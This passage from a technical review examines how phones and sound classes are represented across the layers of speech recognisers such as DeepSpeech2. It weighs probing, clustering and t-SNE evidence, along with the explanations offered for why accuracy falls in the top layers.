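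Belinkov and Glass tested whether the skipped frames explain the result. They kept the trained network's weights but made the convolutions move one frame at a time, so every layer produced a vector for every 10 milliseconds and all the probes had the same number of examples. The drop at cnn2 was still large. The recurrent layers again improved step by step and then got worse near the top, but the first recurrent layers started from a smaller drop and the top layers lost less. The skipped frames therefore explain part of the upper layers' poor results, but the overall pattern has some other cause.

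The test has its own weakness, because switching off the skipping gives the recurrent layers four times as many steps per sentence as they were trained on. The recogniser normally outputs the CTC blank for only 5% of frames, presumably because there are few frames to spare for each letter, but without skipping it does so for more than half. The probe is also normally most accurate on the frames where the recogniser outputs a blank, whereas without skipping it does worse on those frames. The two conditions agree on the main pattern, but both are best treated as imperfect measurements, since skipping gives the upper layers too few examples and switching it off runs them in a way they weren't trained for.

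### Clusters without a probe

Belinkov and Glass also examined how the vectors group together without a trained classifier. They ran DeepSpeech2, again without skipping frames, on TIMIT's 400 development sentences and collected more than 100,000 vectors from each layer. They then used k-means to sort each layer's vectors into 500 clusters, assigning each vector to the cluster with the nearest centre. They labelled each cluster with its most common phone and plotted the centres in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep near neighbours close together.

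On the map of the spectrogram, centres with the same phone form fairly clean groups. The groups are hard to make out in the lower layers, partly reappear in rnn4 and rnn5, where the [z] clusters sit together on one side, and fade again in rnn6 and rnn7. Belinkov and Glass consider this mostly in line with the probe's results.

The clustering agrees less well with the probe scores at cnn1, which has the best probe score of any layer even though the groups are harder to see there than in the spectrogram. A probe can use the few directions in a vector that separate phones and ignore the rest, but k-means gives weight to every large difference, including differences between voices. A probe can therefore identify phones easily from a layer whose clusters look disordered.

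Many of the clusters are also very mixed. Belinkov and Glass drew a second set of maps without the least pure clusters, but they kept any cluster whose most common phone made up at least 10 to 20% of its members, which is a low threshold. The groups were easier to see in every layer of these maps, most of all in rnn5. Since the maps show phones and the groups are judged by eye, the maps are at best weak support for any claim about sound classes.

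### The six sound classes

The upper layers of a recogniser might encode individual phones less clearly because they represent more abstract categories. For example, they could distinguish [m] from [n] less well while separating nasals from other sounds better. Belinkov and Glass therefore asked whether higher layers are more informative about classes than about phones. They assigned TIMIT's phones to the six classes and trained new probes to predict the class.

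The majority baseline is now the share of vowel frames. In the list that Belinkov gives of training frames per phone, the 20 vowel symbols add up to 43% of the total. The stops, with their closures, come to 20%, the fricatives to 17%, the semivowels and glides to 9%, the nasals to 7% and the affricates to 1.3%. (Pauses make up the rest.)

At every layer, the probe did better than always answering "vowel". The best results came from the spectrogram and cnn1. Accuracy fell at cnn2, then rose through the recurrent layers before dropping at the last one. Belinkov and Glass published the class accuracies only as a chart, so the order of the layers is clearer than the exact differences between them. They conclude that higher layers do not seem to produce better representations of abstract sound classes.

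Scores for sound classes change across the layers in nearly the same way as scores for phones, and so do scores for the standard set of 48 phones made by merging TIMIT's 60 labels. This similarity counts against the idea that representations grow more abstract with depth. If the upper layers had been replacing phone information with class information, the class scores should have held steady or improved where the phone scores fell.

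In this recogniser, depth did not make the sound classes easier to read when the probe was given one vector at a time. The result does not show whether DeepSpeech2 uses the classes to produce its letters, and it may not hold for other speech recognisers. Belinkov and Glass studied only one family of CTC networks from the 2010s, on one corpus of carefully read English, with one kind of probe. In earlier experiments on networks trained to recognise phones, readability had improved with depth, which suggests that the training task matters.

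### Telling classes apart, and telling phones apart within a class

Overall accuracy could hide an improvement in one class, particularly a rare one. Belinkov and Glass therefore compared rnn5 with the spectrogram class by class, using two versions of F1. Inter-class F1 comes from the probe that predicts classes, and it is high for nasals if the probe finds most of them and rarely labels anything else a nasal. Intra-class F1 comes from the probe that predicts phones, and it excludes confusions with other classes. It is high for nasals if the probe rarely mistakes one nasal for another.

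The paper describes intra-class F1 as "micro-averaged", a term a reviewer had queried. Micro-averaging usually means pooling the right and wrong answers for all the phones in a class before computing F1, so common phones count for more. When confusions with phones outside the class are left out, the result is the share of the remaining frames given the correct phone. Here is an invented example with 20 nasal frames.

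| | Spectrogram | Deeper layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal frames that the class probe finds | 16 | 14 |
| Other frames that it calls nasal | 4 | 6 |
| Inter-class F1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Nasal frames to which the phone probe gives some nasal label | 16 | 14 |
| Frames among these with the right nasal | 11 | 12 |
| Intra-class F1 | 11/16 = 0.69 | 12/14 = 0.86 |

In the example, the deeper layer is worse at separating nasals from other sounds but better at separating them from one another. Belinkov and Glass found this pattern for nasals at rnn5, but both scores got worse for most other classes.

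They take the nasal result to mean that rnn5 distinguishes better between different nasals. This is plausible because the nasal sound itself differs little between [m] and [n], and listeners rely partly on how the neighbouring vowel moves into or out of it. A single spectrogram frame from the middle of the nasal doesn't contain that movement.

Part of the improvement could also come from how intra-class F1 is calculated. It leaves out any frame that the phone probe mistakes for a sound of another class, and those frames are likely to be the unclear ones. In the example, suppose the two frames that drop out were both among the five labelled as the wrong nasal, and nothing else changed. Intra-class F1 would rise from 11/16 to 11/14, or from 0.69 to 0.79, even though the probe identified no more nasals correctly at the deeper layer. The real inter-class score for nasals fell at rnn5, so some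 of this may have happened there.

### Confusions and the exception of the affricates

The class probes mostly make mistakes that a person reading a spectrogram might also make. They confuse semivowels with vowels, and affricates with stops and fricatives. Some of the semivowel errors reveal little about the recogniser, because TIMIT's transcribers had to place many of the boundaries between semivowels and vowels by rule.

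Affricates are the only class that improves at rnn5 on both measures. The probe separates them better from other classes and also does better on [ch] and [jh] individually. With the set of 48 phones, Belinkov reports that F1 rises from 7.2% on the spectrogram to 42.5% at rnn5 for [ch], and from 8.3% to 34.9% for [jh]. These gains hardly affect overall accuracy because only about one frame in 75 belongs to an affricate.

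Belinkov and Glass suggest that a complex sound like an affricate may need more context, and TIMIT's labels make this very likely. In the corpus's symbol list (Linguistic Data Consortium, 1990), the closures of [ch] and [jh] have the same labels as those of [t] and [d], so only the noisy second half of an affricate has its own label. A vector at rnn5 can reflect the silence before that noise, which a single spectrogram frame can't, so the improvement may have little to do with forming a category of affricates.

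Access to the silence can't fully explain the improvement, though. A cnn2 vector covers about a third of a second, usually enough to include both the closure and the noise, yet the probe confuses affricates more at cnn2 than at rnn5. The recurrent layers must have put their input into a form that a small probe can use. For [jh], the improvement continues up to rnn7, even though overall phone accuracy has dropped to 21.6% there.

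## Networks trained on sound labels, where deeper layers separate the classes better

Older recognisers had acoustic models trained on phone labels. Studies of these networks mostly found that sounds become easier to tell apart from one layer to the next. Belinkov and Glass looked for this pattern in DeepSpeech2 and did not find it.

In the late 1980s, Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues found that such a network could discover phonetic properties by itself. Their network, described in *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks*, recognised 98.5% of its test phonemes, compared with 93.7% for the best of several statistical models. It had learned to detect the start of a vowel and a rising or falling second formant.

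### Units that respond to manner and place

*Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2015) examines the individual units of a phoneme recogniser. According to Mesgarani's lecture slides, *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech*, the network has 41 outputs and five hidden layers of 256 units, and was trained on recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. Its input is 11 frames, a little over a tenth of a second of sound, together with measures of how fast the spectrum is changing.

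The layers are fully connected and have no recurrence, so every layer works from the same 11 frames. If phones are easier to identify in the fifth layer than in the first, this can't be because the fifth layer covers a wider stretch of sound. In DeepSpeech2, the effects of context and depth are much harder to separate.

Nagamine and colleagues used the phoneme selectivity index to measure what each unit responds to. Neuroscientists had developed the index for electrodes on the human auditory cortex. For each phoneme, it counts how many other phonemes activate the unit significantly less. A unit that scores at least 25 for /t/ counts as selective for /t/. A unit's scores across all phonemes show which phonemes it groups together.

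Nagamine and colleagues found that units in the first hidden layer were already selective for particular manners and places of articulation, and that this selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. One unit in Mesgarani's slides responds to [b], [d], [g], [p], [t], [k] and both affricates, all of which begin with a closure. Another responds only to the voiceless members of that group. A third responds to [f], [v], [b], [p] and [m], which all involve the lips. These groups match phonological features better than they match the six sound classes, because the closure unit doesn't distinguish stops from affricates and the lip unit responds to stops, fricatives and a nasal.

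Different units selective for the same phoneme respond to different versions of it. The 2015 study grouped instances of /t/ by how they affected such units in the first layer. One group consisted mostly of /t/ sounds that followed a hissing sound such as [s], and another mostly of /t/ sounds in other contexts. One unit responded to both the hiss and the /t/ after it, while two others responded only to the /t/. The first layer therefore has several detectors for different kinds of /t/ rather than a single detector for the phoneme.

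Selective units are only indirect evidence of how well a whole layer distinguishes phones, since a count of them could miss information spread over many units. Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on TIMIT and estimated how much information each unit carried about the phone. Higher layers had fewer highly informative units, but each layer as a whole distinguished phones better than the layers below it. The information had become spread over many units.

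### Which sounds gain most from depth

*On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models* (Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani, 2016) examines what successive layers do to the sounds. Mesgarani's slides outline two of the measurements. The first is the nonlinear part of the network's transformations, meaning whatever a linear regression fitted to them can't predict. The second is how accurately a simple classifier trained on each layer identifies the phoneme. Both increased with depth.

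The researchers compared instances of the voiceless stops [p], [t] and [k], the example in the slides, that were easy to tell apart with instances that were hard. The network progressively moved the three sounds further apart. The 2016 study found that the first layers largely dealt with the easy instances, while the deeper layers were devoted more to the difficult ones.

This is good evidence that deeper layers separate phones better, but weaker evidence that they separate sound classes better. [p], [t] and [k] are all stops, so telling them apart does not help separate stops from vowels. If the lower layers handle the easy distinctions, they should also separate most of the broad classes, since a vowel sounds very different from a voiceless stop. Depth would then matter mainly for classes with less clear boundaries, such as semivowels and affricates.

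Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017), in *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, looked at the computation itself. For any one input x, a unit's output equals its summed input times some factor. Let the diagonal matrix $D_i(x)$ hold these factors for layer i, and let $W_i$ be the layer's weights. Leaving out constant terms, the scores for the phonemes are

$$f(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1\; x = M(x)\, x$$

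For a given input, the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix M(x). This matrix changes with the input, whereas a linear network would apply the same matrix to every sound. Comparing the matrices for different instances therefore shows how the network processes them. In a talk on the work, *Feature Representation and Transformation in Multilayer Perceptron Acoustic Models*, Nagamine (2017) described the result as a set of templates that model the variations of each class. The network gives all versions of a phoneme the same label by processing them differently.

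### Clusters in a French network

Deeper layers also separate the classes better in a convolutional network trained on French speech. In *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016) trained a network with two convolutional layers and three fully connected ones to recognise 33 French phones, using 100 hours of newspaper text read aloud by 120 people. They ran 100 examples of each phone through the network and sorted each layer's vectors into 33 clusters without using the labels.

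Each cluster was named after its most common phone, and the clustering was then scored with F1. The score was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the raw input, 0.34 for the first convolutional layer and 0.74 for the last fully connected layer. The raw input was the same 11-frame window that the network received, which makes it a fairer baseline than a single spectrogram frame.

The size of the rise is less trustworthy, because Pellegrini and Mouysset used only examples that the network had classified correctly. The network classifies sounds from the vectors of its last hidden layer, so this selection favours examples that the last layer separates well, without favouring the lower layers to the same degree. The network's phone error rate was 26.7%, so a random selection would have included many examples that were less clearly separated.

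Pellegrini and Mouysset also used an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically, and it produced seven. One held 92% of the nasal consonants, one 81% of four fricatives and one 68% of the stops. The other four were clusters of close, open, rounded and nasal vowels. Two of the French semivowels were grouped with the vowels they resemble, and the French r and l were scattered over several clusters. The groups are close to those a phonetician would use, although the network was not given them.

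However, the groups don't need many layers to appear. When Pellegrini and Mouysset averaged the examples of each phone and plotted the first convolutional layer, the voiceless stops sat together near the voiced ones, the fricatives formed two groups by voicing, and most of the vowels lay together. Averaging removes most of the variation between examples, so the classes look better separated in the plot than they are in the layer. Still, the plot fits the finding that manner and place appear in the first layer of the English network. The rise from 0.34 to 0.74 is for 33 individual phones, and there is no matching figure for the classes.

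### Removing the labels

Räsänen and colleagues tested whether depth improves the representation of phones whatever a network is trained to do, or whether the labels are responsible, by training networks on TIMIT with and without labels. The labelled network had five layers of 256 units, as in the 2015 study. The unlabelled ones were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their own input, and deep belief networks, which build a statistical model of the input one layer at a time. In most versions the middle layers were narrow, which forces the network to find a compact description of the sound. The researchers reasoned that the most compact description might be the phone.

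The researchers used a nearest-neighbour classifier to measure how well each layer distinguished phones. It labels a vector by a vote among the most similar labelled vectors. It has no weights to train, so layers with longer vectors don't get a larger classifier.

In networks trained with labels, phone accuracy rose with depth by up to 11%, and the speaker's gender became harder to identify. In networks trained without labels, the largest gain over the input was 2.7%, and gender remained just as easy to identify. The table gives the phone accuracy for some of the networks trained without labels.

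| Network trained without labels | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network, 256 units per layer | 62.0% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Autoencoder, 256 units per layer | 64.0% | 59.9% | 64.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| Autoencoder, widening to 1,024 units | 62.4% | 61.5% | 64.9% | 65.7% | 65.5% |
| Autoencoder, narrowing to 8 units | 60.6% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 55.5% |

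The result was similar with a shorter input window and with recordings of one speaker using about 80 words. So for these designs, the labels explain the improvement, not the depth.

The test sample probably contains many vowels and fricatives but very few stops. Räsänen and colleagues left out closures, and they kept a window only if at least 10 of its 11 frames belonged to one phone, so the phone had to last at least about 100 milliseconds. The release of the d in "dark", at 26 milliseconds, was too short to be included.

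The result also does not hold for every way of training without labels. *A hierarchical sparse coding model predicts acoustic feature encoding in both auditory midbrain and cortex* describes a sparse coding network, which represents sound with as few active units as possible. Its higher layers showed distinctive phoneme selectivity, but its lower layers did not. This finding concerns single units, though, and Räsänen and colleagues had shown that single units can be a poor guide to what a layer distinguishes. Later self-supervised transformers are a clearer exception, since they learn phonetic distinctions without transcripts.

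### Labels for vowels and consonants only

Scharenborg, van der Gouw and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Speech in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether a network trained with much coarser labels would still form finer groups of sounds. Their network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and only two outputs, "vowel" and "consonant". They trained it on read Dutch speech, again with 11-frame windows.

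The network classified 85.5% of frames correctly. It did well on fricatives (92.1%) and stops (91.0%), and worst on the approximants, the Dutch [l], [r], [w] and [j] (63.8%). Scharenborg and colleagues describe even the weakest of these results as well above chance, but that overstates the result for [j], which was 53.8% when guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. Approximants sound a lot like vowels, and Dutch counts them as consonants largely because they can't form the core of a syllable, which is hard to detect from a window of 11 frames.

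Scharenborg and colleagues then took 1,024 test frames and used t-SNE to map each layer in two dimensions. Vowels and consonants were only slightly separated on the map of the input. By the third layer, they formed a fairly clear vowel cluster and two consonant clusters, one of them almost entirely stops and fricatives. Stops and fricatives were separate within that cluster, although the network was trained to give both the same label. Nasals and approximants were less distinct. Consonants formed few clear groups by place of articulation, but vowels grouped into front, central and back.

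How much this proves depends on how t-SNE works. For every pair of frames i and j, it computes how close they are as neighbours in the layer ($p_{ij}$) and on the map ($q_{ij}$), and it moves the points on the map to reduce

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A term is large when the map places two near neighbours far apart. If two frames are far apart in the layer, $p_{ij}$ is almost zero, so their term stays small wherever the map places them. The map is therefore a reasonable guide to which frames are close neighbours but a poor one to the distance between clusters. Scharenborg and colleagues describe one consonant cluster as "far removed from the rest", but its distance on the map is weak evidence of its distance in the layer. The number of clusters can also change with the perplexity, which sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point, and the study used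 only one value, 25.

A missing cluster is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because a probe might still separate sounds that form no clear groups on the map, as with cnn1 in DeepSpeech2. Scharenborg and colleagues trained no probes, so their suggestion that networks fail to learn consonants' place of articulation by themselves goes further than the map supports.

Stops and fricatives are separate in the third layer, but Scharenborg and colleagues coloured the frames by manner of articulation only for that layer, so there is no such map of the input to compare it with. The network may have formed the two groups, or it may just have kept a difference that is already clear in the spectrogram. The second explanation seems more likely, since the training did not require the network to tell stops from fricatives.

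### What training on labels guarantees

For a network trained on phones, good separation in the top layer is almost guaranteed. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations for each phone and chooses the phone with the highest score. It is in effect a linear probe, and training adjusts the hidden layers to make it accurate. If the output layer identifies the correct phone 70% of the time, a linear probe for phones on the last hidden layer can reach 70% too. Accuracy is at least as high when the same answers are scored only on sound class.

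Training doesn't guarantee that the separation between classes will improve gradually across the layers, or that similar phones will end up together. Training with the usual phone labels penalises confusing [m] with [n] as much as confusing [m] with [s]. Räsänen and colleagues instead gave each phone a random list of 40 numbers as its target, so the targets contained no information about which phones belong to the same class. The groups that appear in labelled networks must therefore come largely from the sound itself, with the labels sharpening the boundaries between phones.

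Networks trained on sound labels show that deeper layers can separate phones better when training encourages it, but this may not hold for recognisers trained on text. DeepSpeech2's output layer depends on the letters being separable, and its hidden layers can achieve that without keeping phones distinct at every frame.

*A tale of two lexica* describes two networks that received the same speech input. One learned to map spoken words to their sound structure, and the other learned to map them to their meaning. Both identified words equally well. Decoding from the hidden units revealed articulatory features in the network trained on sound structure and semantic features in the one trained on meaning. Yet both networks' errors tended to be words that sounded like the correct one, so even training on meaning had not removed the influence of sound.

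## Why the top layers of a character-trained recogniser score lower

Probes identify phones and sound classes less accurately from DeepSpeech2's last recurrent layers than from the layers just below them. This could be evidence against the view that the network builds up these categories layer by layer. But a probe that reads one vector at a time could also score lower because the top layers hold the information at a slightly different time step, organise it around letters, or mix each sound with its neighbours. Researchers have tested these explanations, though mostly on individual phonemes rather than sound classes.

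### Outputs that come late

A reviewer of Belinkov and Glass's paper pointed out that CTC networks can output a symbol well after the sound it stands for. Suppose the burst of the [k] in "cat" lasts 30 milliseconds and the top layer represents it 80 milliseconds late. The speaker has moved on to the vowel by then, so the probe receives a vector that represents a stop but is labelled as a vowel. The probe's accuracy would drop even though the layer had lost no information about the sound.

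Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) found such delays in *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*. They trained CTC networks to output phones from Google voice searches and compared the timing with that of a conventional acoustic model. Networks that process the audio only forwards were about 300 milliseconds late, which is longer than the whole word "she" in the TIMIT sentence described earlier. Delaying its output lets a network use more of the sound, and CTC has no penalty for lateness.

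DeepSpeech2 runs its recurrent layers in both directions, so delaying its output helps it less than it would help a forward-only model. In *Reducing Bias in Production Speech Models* (2017), a forward-only CTC model placed its symbols five time steps later than a bidirectional one. But a bidirectional network's outputs may still come before or after the evidence for them in the audio, according to *Towards Real-time Mispronunciation Detection in Kids' Speech* (2020).

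The timing mismatch between a network's outputs and the audio can be large even without recurrent layers. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (2021) examines a convolutional network trained with CTC to output TIMIT's phones. Each output depends on a stretch of audio, and the predicted phone matched the one spoken at the centre of that stretch in only 3.7% of cases. It matched the phone spoken at the moment that most influenced the output in 59.3% of cases.

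The reviewer suggested giving the probe a window of neighbouring frames, or retraining the recogniser with a limit on how late it may output a symbol. Belinkov and Glass tried the window on DeepSpeech2 without frame skipping. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, but the overall pattern across the layers stayed the same, and accuracy still fell at the top. The rise alone is weak evidence of a delay, because neighbouring frames help to identify a sound even when nothing is late. The fall also became somewhat milder, which is better evidence, since the top layers must have gained slightly more from the window than the layers below them. Belinkov and Glass conclude that some shift in timing may occur, but that it is probably limited in a bidirectional network.

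Chrupała and colleagues also tested whole utterances by averaging each layer's vectors over the recording. This removes their timing, so a delay in encoding a sound can't affect the score. In their transformer recogniser, which has twelve transformer layers in its encoder, phonemes were still easiest to read from layers shortly before the last one, as with probes on single frames. So timing alone doesn't explain the top layer's lower score, at least in that system.

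### The same curve in English and Arabic

In *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019) looked for the pattern in other recordings and another language, and then investigated why scores fall in the top layers. They used DeepSpeech2-light for English and trained a second network of the same design on 700 hours of Arabic television from Al Jazeera.

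They probed the English network on LibriSpeech and TED talks, and the Arabic one on more television. None of these recordings has hand-corrected boundaries like TIMIT's, so the researchers built conventional recognisers and used them as forced aligners. The aligners labelled every frame with a phoneme and a letter, and the researchers derived its manner and place of articulation from the phoneme. This gave 40 phonemes, 7 manners and 9 places for English (counting "vowel" as a place), and 34 phonemes, 9 manners and 12 places for Arabic. The probe had the same design as in the 2017 study.

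On all three sets of recordings, phoneme accuracy rose and fell across the layers much as it had on TIMIT, including the fall at the last recurrent layer. Most manners and places of articulation followed the same pattern. Among the manners, vowels, fricatives, nasals and stops had the highest F1 scores, while affricates and the Arabic l and r were harder. The probe did better on consonants made with the lips, at or just past the ridge behind the upper teeth, or at the soft palate than on those made at the teeth or in the throat.

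Belinkov and colleagues computed the correlation between the English and Arabic layer curves for each manner of articulation. It was 0.74 for vowels, 0.85 for fricatives, 0.91 for stops and 0.93 for both nasals and affricates. The lower figure for vowels is unsurprising, because English has far more vowels than Arabic, which has three short ones in this classification. For consonants made with the lips, the correlation was 0.98 even though the two groups contain different consonants, with [f], [v] and [p] in the English group and [w] in the Arabic one.

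These correlations are good evidence that the overall shape carries over from one language to the other, but very weak evidence that the fall at the top does. Each curve has only eight points, one for the input and seven for the hidden layers, and the large drop at the second convolutional layer dominates the correlations. In an invented example, the F1 scores for stops in one language are 60, 68, 35, 42, 48, 52, 55 and 52. If the other language had the same scores except for a 58 at the last layer, the correlation would still be 0.98, even though its curve would rise at the top instead of falling.

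Belinkov and colleagues also repeated the window test, giving the probe seven extra vectors on each side. At the network's normal rate of one vector every 40 milliseconds, seven vectors cover 280 milliseconds in each direction, nearly the delay that Sak and colleagues measured. On LibriSpeech, the window added about 20 points in the first two recurrent layers but only 14 to 15 in the other three. If delay caused the fall, the last layer should have gained clearly more than the layer below it. The figures are too coarse to rule out a difference of about a point between those two layers, but the delay explanation fits these results less well than those of the 2017 test.

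More likely, the gain is smaller because the upper recurrent layers already contain information from the surrounding frames, so a window adds less new information.

### Letters instead of phonemes

The top layers might also be organised around spelling. In his thesis, Belinkov gives the example of the letter c, which can stand for [s], as in "city", or [k], as in "cat". Keeping the two sounds apart may help in the middle of the network, but close to the output both must lead to the same letter, so the difference between a fricative and a stop no longer matters there. If this explains the lower scores, a probe trained to predict letters should not score lower in the top layers.

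Belinkov and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the letter at each frame and compared the relative fall at the last layer:

$$\text{fall} = \frac{a_4 - a_5}{a_4}$$

Here $a_4$ and $a_5$ are the probe's accuracies at the fourth and fifth recurrent layers, the last two in the network.

| Recordings | Fall for phonemes | Fall for letters | Letters as a share of phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|
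| TED talks (English) | 6.36% | 5.05% | 79% |
| LibriSpeech (English) | 5.49% | 4.35% | 79% |
| Al Jazeera (Arabic) | 12.94% | 10.60% | 82% |

The fall is smaller for letters in all three cases, as the spelling explanation predicts, but about four fifths of it remains. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that the top layers do lean towards letters and that this can't fully explain the fall.

The test may underestimate the role of spelling, though. The forced aligner assigns a letter to every frame, while CTC only requires the network to output the letters in the right order. A top layer could therefore produce an excellent transcript but score badly on these labels, because it represents the letters at different times from the aligner. Letters and phonemes also largely coincide in ordinary words, so anything that makes phonemes harder to decode from a layer will usually lower its letter score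 too.

*Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) avoids the timing problem by training its probe with CTC, so the probe also only has to get the letters in order. The study probed w2v-BERT 2.0, a self-supervised speech model with 24 layers, before and after fine-tuning it to recognise Garhwali, a language of northern India. Before fine-tuning, the sixteenth layer had the lowest word error rate of the layers tested, at 85.8%, while the top layer's was 99.5%. After fine-tuning, the error rate fell steadily with depth, to 46.6% at the top layer.

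The good score at the top is nearly guaranteed, as it is for phones in a network trained on phone labels. The difference between layers is more informative. Fine-tuning lowered the word error rate by 9 points at the fourth layer and by 53 at the twenty-fourth. This comes from a single training run, but it suggests that changing the training target mostly affects the layers close to the output.

### Sounds further away

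Belinkov and Glass proposed another explanation for the lower scores in DeepSpeech2's top layers. To spell "bought", a network has to relate letters that are some distance apart, and the top layers might hold this long-distance information instead of details about the current sound.

Belinkov and colleagues tested this by training probes to predict the phoneme one, two or three places before or after the current one. If the last layer had replaced local detail with information about the surrounding sounds, probes should predict these neighbouring phonemes at least as well from that layer as from the one below.

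The results were mixed. In the Arabic recordings, scores at the last layer fell by only 2 to 6% for phonemes two or three places ahead, but by 14% for past phonemes. In English, they fell by 1.4% for the phoneme three places ahead and 12% for the one two places ahead. It is hard to see why a layer would lose much more information about the second phoneme ahead than about the third, so at least one of these figures may be largely noise. For letters, the fall was about 3% at three places in either direction.

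The small falls for future phonemes are also weaker evidence than they look, because there is little information about the future for the last layer to lose. Accuracy declined only moderately up to three phonemes back, but it collapsed when the probe had to predict even one phoneme ahead. Belinkov and colleagues attribute this to the recurrent layers running only forwards. (The 2017 paper describes DeepSpeech2-light as bidirectional, but this result fits the later description better.) A forward-only network has not yet processed the coming sounds, apart from the little that the convolutional layers let through, so the probe mostly has to rely on which phonemes usually come next.

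When the labels were shifted to past phonemes, accuracy was lower than for the current phoneme and still fell in the top layers. This suggests that the fall is not simply due to the last layer running one phoneme late. If it were, the last layer's accuracy should be highest for the previous phoneme, and the fall should disappear with those labels.

This doesn't rule out other kinds of long-distance information. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) finds that the upper layers of self-supervised transformers contain word information that is partly independent of phonemes. A probe for shifted phonemes would not detect it.

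### A convolutional recogniser with groups near the top

In one recogniser trained to output letters, sound classes seemed to emerge in the top layers instead of fading. The network has eleven convolutional layers and no recurrent ones. *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug, Knaebel and Stober, 2018) examined whether such a network forms phonemes before it predicts letters. *Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020) studied the same network with a better method.

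Krug and Stober adapt a technique from brain research that averages many recordings of the response to one stimulus to remove unrelated activity. For every frame and layer, they find the moment at which the activations matter most to the predicted letter, and shift the activations to centre that moment. They then average the results over all examples of a phoneme, subtract the average over all the data, and mask values that have little influence on the prediction. This gives every phoneme a profile in every layer. Because the method aligns the activations first, a late output should harm its results less than those of a probe on a fixed frame.

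Krug and Stober then clustered the profiles and measured how distinct the clusters were with the silhouette score. For a single profile it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where a is the profile's average distance to the others in its own cluster and b its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart. For phonemes it dropped from the input to the fifth layer and was highest at the ninth. But the clusters at the ninth layer were large and did not match any phonetic categories. Recognisable categories appeared only from the tenth layer on, where the score was lower.

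The labels may partly explain why this looks like the opposite of the pattern in DeepSpeech2. LibriSpeech has no phoneme labels, so Krug and Stober derived them from the spelling, using a model trained on a pronunciation dictionary. Phonemes that group together near the output may therefore do so partly because they share letters. For example, "cats" and "dogs" end in the sounds [s] and [z], but both are written with an s. A layer that grouped these sounds by letter would appear to encode fricatives as a class. The tenth and eleventh layers are also much larger than the others, which makes their distances hard to compare with those in lower layers.

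The 2021 study, from the same laboratory, used TIMIT's hand-made labels instead and got a different result. Its letter-trained network is similar but has twelve layers. At the fifth layer, nasals formed one cluster, [s], [z], [sh] and [zh] formed another, and the stops [k], [p], [b] and [g] formed a third. Several other clusters held vowels and semivowels. At the output layer, only the marker for pauses stood apart, and no cluster matched a phonetic category. The silhouette score for phonemes was lowest at the fifth layer, where the clusters best matched phonetic categories, so the score is a poor guide to where sound classes appear.

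This network learned from TIMIT alone, a few hours of speech, and recognises new speech poorly. The study also did not examine the clusters at the tenth and eleventh layers closely, so groups may exist there too. The study is still the better evidence because its labels describe what the speakers said. In both this network and DeepSpeech2, phonetic groups are less clear at the very top.

For comparison, the researchers trained a network's five lowest layers on phonemes before adding the layers for letters. At the fifth layer, the phonemes were spread out evenly instead of forming classes. A layer can therefore distinguish individual phonemes well without placing similar ones together. Visible groups of nasals or fricatives may even indicate that the network distinguishes their members poorly.

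### A network that never learned to spell

*Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech* (Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała, 2017) studies a network trained to match images with spoken descriptions of them, without letters or CTC. A convolutional layer and five recurrent layers process the speech, and a final layer condenses the whole description into one vector, which should be close to the vector of the right image. The speech is synthetic, which makes it easier to process than human recordings.

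The researchers averaged each layer's vectors over the length of a phoneme and trained a linear probe to identify the phoneme from the average. Averaging makes the result less sensitive to small delays. The probe did best on the first two recurrent layers, much better than on the acoustic input, and got steadily worse on later layers, although the fifth still contained a good deal of information about phonemes.

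A test without a trained probe gave the same order. It uses three syllables, such as "be", "me" and "my", where "me" shares a vowel with "be" and a consonant with "my". A layer is correct if it places "my" closer to "me" than to "be". Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Over 34,288 such triples, accuracy was 72% for the input, 84% at the second recurrent layer, 75% at the fifth and 67% for the final vector.

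When the two competing phonemes belonged to the same sound class, vowels were the easiest to tell apart, but their accuracy fell the most in the higher layers. Accuracy for fricatives and approximants started low and peaked around the second recurrent layer. Alishahi and colleagues also clustered the phonemes by their average vectors. At the first recurrent layer, the clusters largely matched the sound classes, apart from some mixing of [b] and [g] with vowels that involve similar movements of the lips or tongue.

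This network never produces text, so neither spelling nor the loose timing of CTC can explain why its phoneme scores decline. But the decline doesn't occur in every network of this kind. Chrupała and colleagues later trained a speech-and-image model with four recurrent layers on human recordings, and phonemes were mostly easiest to decode from the third and fourth layers. The two models differ in depth, type of recurrent layer and training data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the contrasting results.

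### What remains of the explanations

Timing probably accounts for a small part of the drop in DeepSpeech2's top-layer scores. In the lighter model, an emphasis on letters seems to account for roughly a fifth of the drop, perhaps more. Little evidence suggests that the top layers store neighbouring phonemes instead of the current one.

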